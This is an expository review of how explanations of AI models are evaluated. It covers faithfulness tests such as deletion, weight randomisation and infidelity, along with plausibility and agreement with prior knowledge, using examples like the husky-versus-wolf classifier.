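# Relevance, Agreement with Prior Knowledge and Controllability in Explanations of AI Models, and Their Relation to Faithfulness

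## What is being explained, to whom, and how explanations are judged

An explanation of an AI model describes, in terms a person can follow, how the model works or why it produced a particular output. The field that studies such explanations is called explainable AI. It exists because the most accurate models are often the hardest to understand. A neural network, for example, may combine millions of numbers in ways that nobody can trace by inspection. A developer may want an explanation to find faults in the model, while an applicant rejected by a bank may want one to contest the decision or do better next time.

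How useful an explanation is to its reader is a separate question from whether it accurately describes the model. Much of the dispute in the field is about how far usefulness is evidence of accuracy.

### The model, the explanation and the reader

Nauta, Trienes and colleagues (2022), in *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods*, define an explanation as a presentation, in human-understandable terms, of some aspect of a machine learning model's reasoning, functioning or behaviour. Their notation separates the model from the method that explains it. The model, *f*, takes an input *x* and returns an output *f(x)*. The explanation method, *e*, produces an explanation of that output, *e(f(x))*, or of the model as a whole, *e(f)*. The model and its explanation coincide only when the model is simple enough to read directly, such as a short list of rules.

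Distinguishing a model from its explanation matters because either can be wrong on its own. A strange explanation may accurately report a foolish rule that the model learned from bad data, or it may come from a faulty explanation method applied to a sound model. A reader cannot tell which from the explanation alone.

The same model may need different explanations for different readers. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, observe that a machine learning practitioner may be able to interpret a small Bayesian network (a diagram of which variables depend on which), while a lay person would be more comfortable with a few weighted features.

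### Kinds of explanation

Feature attribution gives each input feature a score for its contribution to the output. If a model predicts flu from a patient's record, sneezing and headache might get positive scores and the absence of fatigue a negative one. To explain a prediction about a photograph, LIME, introduced by Ribeiro and colleagues, first divides the picture into patches of similar pixels. It then makes many copies with random patches greyed out, runs the model being explained on each copy, and fits a weighted sum to the results, giving more influence to copies that resemble the original. Each patch's score is its weight in that sum. LIME shows only a handful of patches so that a person can take them in.

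*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) proposed SHAP, which treats a model's features as players on a team and scores them with a rule from game theory for sharing the team's winnings. SHAP starts with no feature known, reveals the features one at a time, records how much each changes the output, and averages these changes over every possible order. In one of the paper's test cases, a model gives a sickness score of 5 to a patient with either fever or cough alone, 2 to a patient with both, and 0 to a patient with neither. For the patient with both, whichever symptom is revealed first adds 5 and the other then subtracts 3. Each symptom therefore averages +1, and the two scores sum to the output of 2. Lundberg and Lee proved that, for a given way of representing missing features, only this division meets three conditions: the scores (with a baseline)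 sum to the output, an absent feature scores zero, and a feature's score never falls when the model changes so that the feature contributes more.

The proviso about missing features matters for photographs, because a pixel has no value that means "missing". Sokol and Flach (2020), in *LIMEtree*, hid all but one patch of a picture that a neural network had labelled "Eskimo dog". When they filled the hidden patches with their average colour, the network still gave that label a probability of 77%, against 83% for the intact picture. When they used black instead, the network's top two answers became Siberian husky and chihuahua. An attribution therefore depends partly on the replacement values chosen by whoever set up the method.

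A surrogate model is a simple model fitted to imitate the explained model and shown as its explanation. It may imitate the model everywhere, as a decision tree trained to reproduce a neural network's answers does, or only near one input. LIME's weighted sum is a local surrogate, so the kinds of explanation overlap. Sokol and Flach replace the sum with a small tree, from which a user can read importance scores, rules and answers to what-if questions. A surrogate can reproduce the explained model's outputs but compute them differently, so matching outputs do not establish faithfulness, which is how accurately an explanation describes what drove the model's output.

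Counterfactual explanations describe a change to the input that would have changed the output. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017), a bank refused you a loan because your income was £30,000, and you would have got it with £45,000. Ideally the change is as small as possible. But several different changes would usually alter the decision, and Wachter and colleagues concede that the smallest is not always the most helpful, because some facts about a person are easier to change than others. A counterfactual shows only how the decision depends on facts outside the model, which is often what an applicant can use, and does not explain the model's internal logic.

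*Teach Me to Explain* (2021), a review of datasets for explaining language-processing systems, divides explanations in words into three formats. Highlights mark the words of the input that support an answer. Free-text explanations are ordinary sentences that need not reuse the input's words, and structured explanations are sentences that follow a fixed scheme. Free text is the most natural to read, but the format does not require it to reflect the model's computation. A free-text explanation that a language model writes for its own answer is called a self-explanation.

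Feature attribution was the most common kind of explanation in the papers from 2014 to 2020 that Nauta and colleagues reviewed. Research has since shifted away from it. In *Position*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) found it in 18% of the explainability papers at three leading conferences in 2023 and 2024, behind work on human-understandable concepts inside models (31%) and on models' internal mechanisms (19%). Practice has shifted less. Of the 34 researchers and practitioners they surveyed about a recent project, 70.6% had used feature attribution.

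### The husky and the wolf

In an experiment that has become the field's standard example, Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies, using 20 images picked by hand so that every wolf stood in snow and no husky did. The classifier was a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) using features from an early layer of Google's Inception network. On 60 further images, it predicted "wolf" if there was snow or a light background at the bottom and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose.

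Ribeiro and colleagues then showed ten of the classifier's predictions to 27 graduate students who had all taken a graduate course in machine learning. Eight predictions were right, but the classifier labelled a wolf without snow "husky" and a husky in snow "wolf". The students said whether they trusted the classifier to work in the real world, why, and how they thought it told the animals apart. Next they saw the same pictures with LIME's explanations and answered the questions again. For the misclassified husky, the explanation consisted of patches of snowy background. Three independent evaluators read the answers and judged whether each student had mentioned snow or the background.

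| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Named snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately built a bad classifier to see whether people could catch it, but some retellings turn this into an accidental discovery. *The Pitfalls of Benchmarking in Algorithm Selection* (2025), for example, presents it as a case where explanation techniques revealed an unsuspected reliance on snow. The group of students in the original experiment was small, and no comparison group took a second look without explanations, so the second look may account for some of the change. Nearly half the students had already thought of snow before they saw the explanations. The result also does not carry over easily to faults that nobody suspects. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting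 Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested three other explanation methods with 200 participants and found that none helped people who had not been warned of the planted signal.

The husky example shows that prior knowledge can help people judge a model but mislead them when they judge an explanation. The explanation correctly showed that the classifier relied on snow, but it looked wrong because anyone who knows animals expects to see a muzzle or a pair of ears. A judge who scored explanations by their overlap with those features would have marked it down, and would have given a high score to a false explanation that highlighted the husky's face. Yet the students' knowledge of animals made the true explanation useful, because it let them see that a classifier relying on snow was a bad one.

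### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) sorts evaluations of explanations by who takes part and what they do. This scheme is the usual starting point for deciding how to judge an explanation.

At the top level of evaluation, experts use the explanations to do the real task. If the explanations are for doctors, the researcher has doctors make diagnoses with them and checks whether the doctors catch more errors. Doshi-Velez and Kim add a demanding baseline, which is how well explanations written by other people help with the same task. This level of evaluation gives the most direct evidence and is the most expensive.

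Human-grounded evaluation uses human participants but simplifies the task so that lay people can do it. Participants may choose the better of two explanations. In forward simulation, they see an input and an explanation and predict the model's output, whether or not that output is correct. They may also say how the input would have to change to produce a different output. The husky test is roughly this kind of evaluation, though its participants were students of machine learning.

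Functional evaluation needs no new participants, because a computer scores the explanation on a proxy for quality, such as the number of features it lists. Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend this mainly when earlier work with people has shown that the proxy is good, but also when a method is immature or an experiment on people would be unethical.

The levels were meant to inform one another, and researchers disagree about how much weight to give human judgments. Nauta and colleagues collect the complaints that user studies are slow, expensive and hard to replicate, and that they favour simple explanations close to what participants expect, even when a less agreeable one matches the model's behaviour more closely. Moshkovitz and colleagues object that many computed scores have not been shown to relate to anything a user needs to do. Both complaints seem fair, though the first concerns whether explanations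 are true to the model and the second whether they are useful.

It also matters what the people in a study know. Lundberg and Lee asked online workers to divide the credit for the sickness score between fever and cough, and counted it in SHAP's favour that its scores matched the workers' answers much better than rival methods' scores did. The workers could see the model's rule, so they were judging the model itself, and their agreement is at least some evidence that the explanation is true. People who know about wolves but nothing about the classifier can't judge the model in this way.

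### The Co-12 properties

Doshi-Velez and Kim's scheme does not specify which qualities to evaluate. Nauta and colleagues compiled a list of twelve from the earlier literature, called the Co-12 properties, and grouped each under its most prominent dimension.

| Group | Property | What it concerns |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Correctness (faithfulness) | How accurately the explanation reports the explained model |
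| Content | Completeness | How much of the model's behaviour it covers |
| Content | Consistency | Whether identical inputs get identical explanations |
| Content | Continuity | Whether similar inputs get similar explanations |
| Content | Contrastivity | Whether it sets this output apart from alternatives |
| Content | Covariate complexity | Whether its features are concepts that people understand |
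| Presentation | Compactness | Its size |
| Presentation | Composition | Its format and organisation |
| Presentation | Confidence | Whether it includes a measure of certainty |
| User | Context (relevance to the user) | Whether it suits the reader's needs and expertise |
| User | Coherence (agreement with prior knowledge) | Whether it fits what the reader or the field believes |
| User | Controllability | Whether the user can question, adjust or correct it |

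Faithfulness falls under content because it is a relation between an explanation and a model, so it does not depend on the reader. The three properties in the user group can be assessed only for a specified reader, so they can be called user-facing properties. Suppose a bank's model would have granted a loan had the applicant been ten years younger. Moshkovitz and colleagues use counterfactuals of this type to show that an explanation can be perfectly faithful but of no practical use, since nobody can act on it. This is true for the applicant, but the same explanation would be highly relevant to an auditor looking for age discrimination.

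Agreement with prior knowledge also depends on the audience, since a person who had only ever seen wolves in winter might find the snow less odd. Controllability does too, because a developer may be able to retrain the model in response to an explanation, while a doctor using the same system has no authority to change it.

These categories overlap somewhat. Covariate complexity is classed under content, but whether people understand a concept depends on the people. *Towards a Comprehensive Human-Centred Evaluation Framework for Explainable AI* (Donoso-Guzmán, Ooge and colleagues, 2023) instead separates properties of the model and the explanation method, properties of the explanation, and the user's perceptions of them. It also compares two of the content properties, correctness and completeness, to precision (the share of listed causes that the model really used) and recall (the share of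 the causes the model used that are listed). An explanation of the husky's label that listed only a single patch of snow would be correct but very likely incomplete.

### What researchers check in practice

Nauta and colleagues used their list to survey the field. They searched the titles of papers at twelve major computer science conferences from 2014 to 2020 for words such as "explain" and "interpret" and found 606 papers. They kept 361 after exclusions, of which 312 introduced a new explanation method. Of these 312, 33% offered only anecdotal evidence, typically a few examples that looked reasonable, and 58% included some quantitative evaluation. User studies appeared in 22%, and only 23% of those studies involved experts in the field of application, or about sixteen papers in seven years. The share relying on anecdotes alone fell over the period, while the share with user studies stayed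 near one in five.

In the newer count by Moshkovitz and colleagues, a language model answered fixed questions about 617 explainability papers from 2023 and 2024, and agreed with human readers on 88% of a small sample of answers. By its count, 77% of the papers introduced new methods, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included user studies. The share with user studies may not have halved since the earlier count, because the two counts cover different conferences and select papers differently. Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025), in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, found a far lower share, 128 papers out of 18,254, or 0.7%. But they read only the 253 papers whose titles or abstracts contained phrases such as "user evaluation", which would miss studies described in other words, so their figure is best taken as a minimum. In all of these counts,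 only a minority of papers tested explanations with people.

In the review by Nauta and colleagues, 73 of the papers with a quantitative evaluation measured only one of the twelve properties, often agreement with prior knowledge. Moshkovitz and colleagues found a similar pattern in their survey of practitioners. The most common check was comparing explanations with expert knowledge, which 44.1% had done, while 11.8% had run user studies. Almost a quarter had either not evaluated faithfulness or had assumed it.

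Comparing an explanation with expert knowledge is easy and feels like verification, but in the husky case it would have led people to reject the true explanation and accept a false one. Relevance and controllability have the same problem, though less obviously. An explanation can answer exactly the right question, or be adjusted to suit the reader, and still misinform them. For all three user-facing properties, we should therefore ask what, if anything, a good score lets us conclude about the explained model.

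## The meaning and measurement of faithfulness

Researchers test the faithfulness of an explanation indirectly. They work out what would follow if the explanation were accurate, then change the model's input, weights or training data and see whether it does. They can't compare the explanation directly with what drove the model's output, because a neural network's output results from millions of small calculations and an explanation is a few words or scores. Researchers test different consequences, so an explanation can pass one test and fail another.

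### Faithful, convincing and useful

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, separate faithfulness from plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people. Suppose a developer trains a second program on human-written explanations and uses it to add a one-sentence justification to each of the model's outputs. The justifications will sound right, but nothing ensures that they reflect the model's computation. The danger is greatest where someone acts on the explanation. For example, a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend might mistake a plausible but unfaithful explanation for the model's actual reasons.

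Usefulness does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because they would trust the model more when the highlights looked sensible. But in every case, the highlights would misreport which words the model relied on. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, therefore treats plausibility, usefulness and faithfulness as separate dimensions of explanation quality.

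Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human judgments of an explanation's quality, because people who could tell whether it was faithful would already understand the model. They also conclude that the tests should not use correct answers supplied by people, because a model's mistakes need explaining as much as its successes. The rule about human judgment has exceptions, as when Lundberg and Lee's workers could see how the model calculated its score, but it holds for the models that most need explaining.

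Jacovi and Goldberg also object to treating faithfulness as all or nothing. An explanation short enough to read must leave something out, so it will fail to match the model on some input, and a critic who looks for such an input will usually find one. Many papers had refuted explanation methods this way. Jacovi and Goldberg would rather know how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or range of inputs. A method might be faithful enough for a model that classifies film reviews but not for one that answers questions.

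### Three assumptions behind the tests

Most tests of faithfulness rest on at least one of three assumptions that Jacovi and Goldberg identified in the literature but did not endorse. Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Plausible to Actionable* that all three are shaky for large language models.

The model assumption is that two models make the same predictions exactly when they reason in the same way. If this is true, a method must be unfaithful if it gives different explanations for two models with identical predictions, and a surrogate model must be unfaithful if its predictions differ from those of the explained model. Forward simulation, in which people predict the output from the explanation, extends this idea to explanations that cannot make predictions themselves. But a surrogate can match the explained model's outputs through a different computation. Language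 models pose a further problem because the same model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against relying on a single run.

Under the prediction assumption, a model gives similar outputs for similar inputs exactly when its reasoning is similar. An explanation that changes greatly when the input and output barely change is then suspect. However, it is hard to say which inputs are similar for a language model, because removing a comma can change the answer even though a person would regard the two prompts as the same. Stability is also easy to achieve without faithfulness. Yeh, Hsieh and colleagues (2019) point out in *On the (In)fidelity and Sensitivity of Explanations* that an explanation that never changes is the most stable one possible.

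According to the linearity assumption, some parts of the input matter more than others, and each part contributes independently. Feature attribution needs something like this to give each feature its own score. The assumption fails whenever features work together, as the words do in "not good". With language models, the answer may also not depend on the input at all. Herrewijnen and colleagues cite cases where models still predicted a sentiment after researchers had removed every word that expressed one. *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) reports that deleting supporting sentences had a bounded effect on generated text, because the models could write plausible text from memory. If removing the words an explanation names leaves the answer unchanged, the explanation may have named the wrong words, or the model may have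 used those words but had another way to reach the same answer.

### Deleting features

The most common tests for feature attribution delete parts of the input. The researcher ranks the features by their scores, deletes the highest-ranked one, runs the model again and records how much its confidence falls. Deleting further features in order produces a curve of confidence against the number of features deleted. If the ranking is faithful, this curve should fall faster than one produced by deleting features at random.

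*ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven text datasets, defines two measures of this kind for an explanation that selects a set of words, *r*, from an input, *x*. Let *p* be the probability that the model gives to the class it originally predicted.

*comprehensiveness = p(x) − p(x without r)*

*sufficiency = p(x) − p(r alone)*

Suppose a model classifies a film review as positive with 90% confidence, and the explanation selects the words "a joy to watch". If deleting those words lowers the confidence to 30%, comprehensiveness is 0.6. If the confidence is 85% given only those words, sufficiency is 0.05. A faithful explanation should have high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency score. For methods that score every word, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results, so that the score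 depends less on the choice of a single cut-off.

Their results for film reviews show that a more plausible explanation can be less faithful. They compared three sets of word scores for the same model. One came from attention weights, which control how strongly a neural network draws on each word when it combines information, another came from LIME, and the third was random. The attention scores agreed better than LIME's with the words that people had marked (0.417 against 0.280, with random scores at 0.259). But deleting LIME's top words affected the model more, with a comprehensiveness of 0.187 against 0.129 for attention and 0.058 for random scores.

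A serious weakness of deletion is that it creates inputs unlike any in the model's training data. The model's confidence may fall because the text has become garbled, even if the deleted words were unimportant. Researchers can retrain the model on inputs with the features removed, but they are then testing a different model. They can also fill the gaps with realistic material, but Nauta and colleagues note that the shape of the hidden region in a picture may still reveal what was there.

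*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) makes this problem part of the definition of faithfulness. An attribution is faithful relative to a set of interventions and a tolerance if its scores predict the effects of those interventions to within the tolerance and training has prepared the model for the altered inputs. This definition is more exact than the usual one, but under it, no attribution tested by masking can count as faithful to a model that has never been trained on masked text, however well the scores predict what the model does.

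Some tests also remove more information for one attribution method than for another, because the methods distribute their scores differently. *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information* (2026) argues that this can make comparisons unfair and proposes a correction for the expected loss.

### Randomising the model

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) altered the model and kept the input the same. They tested saliency maps, which are heatmaps of the pixels that supposedly matter to an image classifier. A network stores what it has learned in its weights, so they replaced the weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and compared the new map with the original at each stage. A map that stays the same throughout cannot reflect anything the network learned.

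Maps based on the gradient, which measures how the output responds to a tiny change in each pixel, changed when Adebayo and colleagues scrambled parts of the network. So did maps from Grad-CAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient method that discards negative values as it works back through the network, produced the same map however much of the network was scrambled. Its maps closely resembled the output of an edge detector, a program that traces outlines without using a trained model. The outline of a bird looks like a sensible explanation for the label "bird", so a person inspecting the map would have little reason to suspect it.

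Some other methods appeared sensitive or insensitive to the model depending on how the maps were compared. Integrated gradients, for example, adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the real one. The bird's shape was still visible in its maps after several stages of randomisation, but the signs of the scores, which show whether a pixel counts for or against the label, were scrambled almost immediately.

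Adebayo and colleagues also shuffled the labels in the training data and trained a network until it had memorised more than 95% of them. An explanation that depends on the relation between images and labels should differ between this network and one trained on the true labels. Guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of a handwritten digit for the network trained on shuffled labels.

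Passing these tests does not prove that a method is faithful, since its maps could change with the weights and still be wrong. Failing them is not conclusive either. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) repeated the weight test on pictures containing several objects, with networks trained to label only one of them. Guided backpropagation highlighted the right object and passed. When a picture contains only one object, a map may have little else to highlight, so similar maps after the weights change do not necessarily mean that the method ignores the model.

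### Data with a known rule

Researchers can also test explanations on data in which only one clue gives the answer. Nauta and colleagues describe an artificial set of flower pictures whose classes differ only in colour. After training a network on the pictures, the researcher checks whether its explanations highlight the coloured area. This test comes closer than the others to comparing an explanation with the correct one, but only if the network has learned the intended rule. Near-perfect accuracy is good evidence that it has, though the network could have used an accidental clue that the researcher overlooked. Applying the explanation method to a model that people can read, such as a small set of rules, removes this doubt, but the method may not work equally well on a neural network.

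Researchers can also use known reasons for a model's outputs to test faithfulness metrics. *A Comparative Study of Faithfulness Metrics for Model Interpretability Methods* (2022) defines a metric's diagnosticity as the probability that it gives the more faithful of two explanations the better score. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* (2025) extends this to explanations in words by editing language models so that the researcher knows which explanation of an answer should count as faithful.

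### The infidelity formula

Yeh and colleagues turned the idea behind deletion into a general formula. Let *φ* be the explanation's list of scores, one per feature, and let *I* be a change to the input, drawn at random from a distribution the researcher chooses.

*infidelity = E[(I·φ − (f(x) − f(x − I)))²]*

The term *I·φ* is the sum of each feature's change multiplied by its score, which gives the change in output that the explanation predicts. The actual change is *f(x) − f(x − I)*. Infidelity is the squared difference between the two, averaged over draws of *I* (the average is written *E*), so lower is better and zero is perfect.

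The linear model *f(x) = 3x₁ + x₂* outputs 5 for the input (1, 2). Suppose the test sets one feature to zero, choosing each feature half the time. Setting *x₁* to zero lowers the output by 3, and setting *x₂* to zero lowers it by 2.

| Scores | Predicted falls (actual: 3 and 2) | Infidelity |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 1), the model's weights | 3 and 2 | 0 |
| (1, 3), the weights swapped | 1 and 6 | (4 + 16) / 2 = 10 |
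| (5, 0), all credit to the first feature | 5 and 0 | (4 + 4) / 2 = 4 |
| (3, 2), each feature's contribution | 3 and 4 | (0 + 4) / 2 = 2 |

The weights score zero here, and would for any change to the input, because the model is linear. The scores in the last row, (3, 2), are correct contributions, and SHAP would give the same scores if zero represented a missing feature. They do badly because the formula multiplies them by the size of the change, which they already include. Yeh and colleagues warn that these two kinds of scores capture different things and should be compared separately. Comparing them directly would penalize SHAP here even though it explained the model correctly.

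The result also depends on which changes the researcher chooses. If the test always sets both features to zero at once, the output falls by 5. Both the weights and the scores (5, 0) predict this exactly, so these scores now have an infidelity of zero even though they ignore the second feature. Yeh and colleagues show that the best explanation depends on the changes used. For tiny changes to single features, it is the gradient. When the test sets one feature at a time to zero, it is occlusion, which scores a feature by the effect of removing it. When the test removes groups of features with a certain weighting, the best explanation yields the Shapley values that SHAP estimates. Several established methods are thus optimal under some version of the test, so the researcher's choice of version largely determines which method scores best.

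### Completeness, accuracy and truth

Completeness is one of three qualities that are easy to confuse with faithfulness. Nauta and colleagues describe a faithful explanation as "nothing but the truth" and a complete one as "the whole truth". An explanation that marks an entire picture, for instance, is complete but uninformative. DeYoung and colleagues remove or keep the whole explanation at once. In Nauta and colleagues' scheme, this tests whether the explanation contains enough to account for the output, so the same measurement can appear as faithfulness in one paper and as completeness in another. "Completeness" can also mean, in a technical sense, that the contributions add up to the change in output from a baseline. Contributions of 5 and 0 would meet that condition in the linear example and still be wrong.

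An explanation can be faithful even if the model is inaccurate, because it can correctly report bad reasoning, as when LIME highlighted patches of snow. A faithful explanation can also be false about the world. *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics* gives the example of a model that correctly answers "No" when asked whether Rihanna is a researcher, based on the fact that she is a singer. An explanation that cites the number of albums she has sold could be true, but it would be unfaithful. If the model instead answered "No" because it had stored the false information that she was a dentist, "she is a dentist" would be the faithful explanation. Similarly, a faithful explanation may show that a bank's model gives higher scores to people with higher incomes, but it does not show that raising someone's income would make them more likely to repay.

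### Why the tests disagree

Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that infidelity, sufficiency and comprehensiveness can rank the same explanations in opposite orders. Their example compares three sets of attribution scores for a model that outputs a score of 20 when all four of its features are present. Sufficiency and comprehensiveness use only the two features with the highest attribution scores, while infidelity uses all four.

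| Explanation | Scores | Top two features | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation does best on one test. Removing the features one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1, which are exactly the values given in explanation A. But the features interact, so removing features 3 and 4 together lowers the output by 19, even though they have the smallest effects when removed singly. All three results are correct because each test measures something different about the model.

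The proof shows only that such reversals can happen, but other work suggests that they are common. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites earlier findings that popular faithfulness metrics correlate only weakly with one another, and that the method that ranks highest on one often ranks lowest on another. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) compared SHAP scores for 116 internal features of a language model with the effects of manipulating those features. In the tests with a linear classifier, the scores correlated modestly with how much a feature mattered (0.256) but essentially not at all with the direction of its effect (−0.054).

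The tests are somewhat related, though. *Investigating the Interplay between Contextual and Parametric Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness under Optimization* (2026) trained three language models to score better on tests of their step-by-step reasoning. Training on tests that focus on the model's parameters consistently improved results on both those tests and tests that focus on its context. Training on one of the context-based tests did not always improve results on the others.

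Shanklin and colleagues consider three possible reasons for disagreement. Researchers might hold rival ideas of what faithfulness is, measure the same quantity with different errors, or fill in the details of one incomplete idea in different ways. They argue for the third. A faithful explanation must be accurate about the model, but a list of highlighted words does not specify what it describes about the model. The list could mean that the output depends on those words, which comprehensiveness tests, or that those words are enough to produce the output, which sufficiency tests. A list of numbers could be a prediction of how the output will change or only a ranking.

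This account fits the eight criteria that Shanklin and colleagues analyse, but they chose only criteria that compare a fixed model's outputs on different inputs. Their framework doesn't cover tests that randomise or retrain the model. Someone who thinks that a faithful explanation must describe the network's internal computation could accept everything they prove and still hold a different idea of faithfulness.

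Shanklin and colleagues advise choosing a test according to what the explanation is for, and reporting the choice and the reasons for it. They apply this to American lenders, who must give rejected applicants the "principal reasons" for the decision. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed selecting those reasons by using Shapley values to divide the difference between the applicant's score and an approved applicant's score among the relevant factors. Shanklin and colleagues favour a comparison with an approved applicant who only just qualified, since the notice is meant to show where the application fell short. The bank's researchers had illustrated their method with a much stronger profile.

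How to treat interacting factors is harder to settle. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. Missed payments add 3, and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. Shapley values split the 4 equally, giving each interacting factor 2, so a notice with room for two reasons would list missed payments and enquiries. Yet correcting either interacting factor would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. The notice would give the applicant no reason to check the record of credit use, even if it were wrong. Ranking factors by the effect of correcting each one alone would solve this problem, but it would fail when either of two problems is enough to trigger a penalty. If an applicant has both, fixing one changes nothing, so neither would appear to matter. Shanklin and colleagues leave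 the choice of method open, which seems right because it depends on whether the notice should mainly assign responsibility or help the applicant.

The same dependence affects any claim that making explanations better for users makes them less faithful. Suppose readers of the four-feature example preferred explanation C to explanation A. Giving them C would make the explanation much less faithful as measured by infidelity, but more faithful as measured by sufficiency or comprehensiveness. Any measured trade-off with faithfulness is therefore a trade-off with one particular test of it, and it matters only as much as that test matters for how the explanation will be used.

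## Agreement with prior knowledge and how it is measured

Agreement with prior knowledge is how far an explanation matches what its reader, or the reader's field, already believes. Researchers have measured it more often than most other qualities of explanations. Jin, Li and Hamarneh (2023), in *Why is plausibility surprisingly problematic as an XAI criterion?*, note that 68 of the 181 papers with a quantitative evaluation in the review by Nauta and colleagues measured it. One reason is that once people have marked the important parts of a set of pictures or texts, a computer can score any number of explanations against their marks.

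### What an explanation can agree with

Nauta and colleagues call this property coherence and define it as consistency with background knowledge, beliefs and general consensus. They treat it as the same thing as plausibility. This definition combines several qualities, and an explanation can have some of them without the others.

Suppose a model classifies a mole as cancerous and the explanation cites its ragged border. Dermatologists regard a ragged border as a warning sign, so the explanation agrees with the consensus of the field, but not with the beliefs of a patient who thinks only size matters. Now suppose the explanation is that the mole is on the left arm and that all moles on the left arm are cancerous. The parts of this explanation fit together, which Nauta and colleagues call internal coherence and distinguish from agreement with prior knowledge. But it contradicts both dermatology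 and the patient's beliefs, and would convince almost nobody.

An explanation can also convince readers without agreeing with their prior beliefs. Herrewijnen and colleagues describe a lay reader who is persuaded by the technical terms in a medical explanation, while a doctor notices that the reasoning is flawed. The lay reader may have no relevant beliefs, and the explanation conflicts with medical knowledge. Surprising explanations can convince people too. In the husky experiment, many more students named snow as a possible feature after seeing the explanations, although people don't normally use snow to tell huskies from wolves.

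Jin and colleagues distinguish a broad and a narrow sense of plausibility. In the broad sense, people judge how reasonable an explanation is. In the narrow sense, a computer calculates how similar the explanation is to one that people supplied earlier. The narrow version is an easier substitute for the broad one, but it can't measure whether an unexpected explanation persuades a reader.

A model's answer may match what people expect when its reasons do not, and vice versa. A classifier that labels a photo of a wolf "wolf" because of the snow gives the expected answer for an unexpected reason. If it labels a husky "wolf" because of the shape of the muzzle, the answer is unexpected but the reason is the kind people expect. Someone judging the muzzle explanation may rate it lower just because the answer is wrong.

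Wrong answers are also a problem for computed scores. If people have marked the pixels that show an animal to be a husky, we can't use their marks to judge what would be a good reason for calling it a wolf. A catalogue of evaluation methods from DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, repeats a recommendation to score only correct, confident predictions. This makes the comparison fairer, but it relies on the assumption that a model with the right answer reached it in the intended way, which the husky classifier did not.

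### Why people prefer explanations that fit their beliefs

The best-known theory of why fit with prior knowledge matters is by the philosopher Paul Thagard. His *Explanatory coherence* (1989) proposed that a hypothesis is acceptable when it coheres better overall than its competitors. Two propositions cohere if one explains the other, if together they explain something else, or if they offer analogous explanations. They are incoherent if they contradict each other. Reports of observations are somewhat acceptable on their own, so a hypothesis becomes more acceptable by explaining observations as well as by fitting people's other beliefs.

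Thagard turned these principles into a computer program called ECHO, which represents each proposition as a node in a network. Coherent propositions raise each other's activation and incoherent ones lower it. The standard link weights are 0.04 for coherence and −0.06 for incoherence, and an explanation's links are weaker the more assumptions it needs. Activation spreads from the observations through the network until each proposition settles at a value between −1 (rejected) and 1 (accepted). A later version of the theory, in *Probabilistic Networks and Explanatory Coherence* (Thagard, 1997), added that two hypotheses explaining the same evidence compete unless something connects them, even if both could be true.

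One of Thagard's test cases was Lavoisier's argument for oxygen against the phlogiston theory, which chemists had long accepted. On Thagard's account, an explanation can contradict an established belief and still be preferred if it accounts for more of the evidence. The usual measures for AI explanations do not allow for this, because they compare an explanation with a fixed set of expected features, and evidence about the model cannot improve its score. By Thagard's principles, "the classifier detects snow" would do well because it explains both the classifier's correct answers and its mistakes. It also does not contradict what people know about huskies, since it is a claim about the classifier rather than the animals.

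*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017), Tim Miller's survey of research on how people explain things, lists probability, simplicity, generality and coherence with prior beliefs as the main criteria by which people judge explanations. Probability matters less than one might expect. In one experiment Miller describes, participants read about a woman with weight gain, fatigue and nausea. They preferred the explanation that she was pregnant to the explanation that she had stopped exercising and had both mononucleosis and a stomach virus. This could be good reasoning, because three separate causes are usually less likely than one. But when the psychologist Tania Lombrozo gave participants disease rates that made several causes together more likely than one, their preference for the single cause weakened but did not disappear.

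An explanation can also be useless because it agrees with prior knowledge. Miller's example is the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger. Oxygen in the atmosphere was a known cause and the faulty seal was only a likely one, but the seal is the better explanation because everyone already takes the oxygen for granted. A score based on agreement alone would not penalise an explanation for repeating what readers already know.

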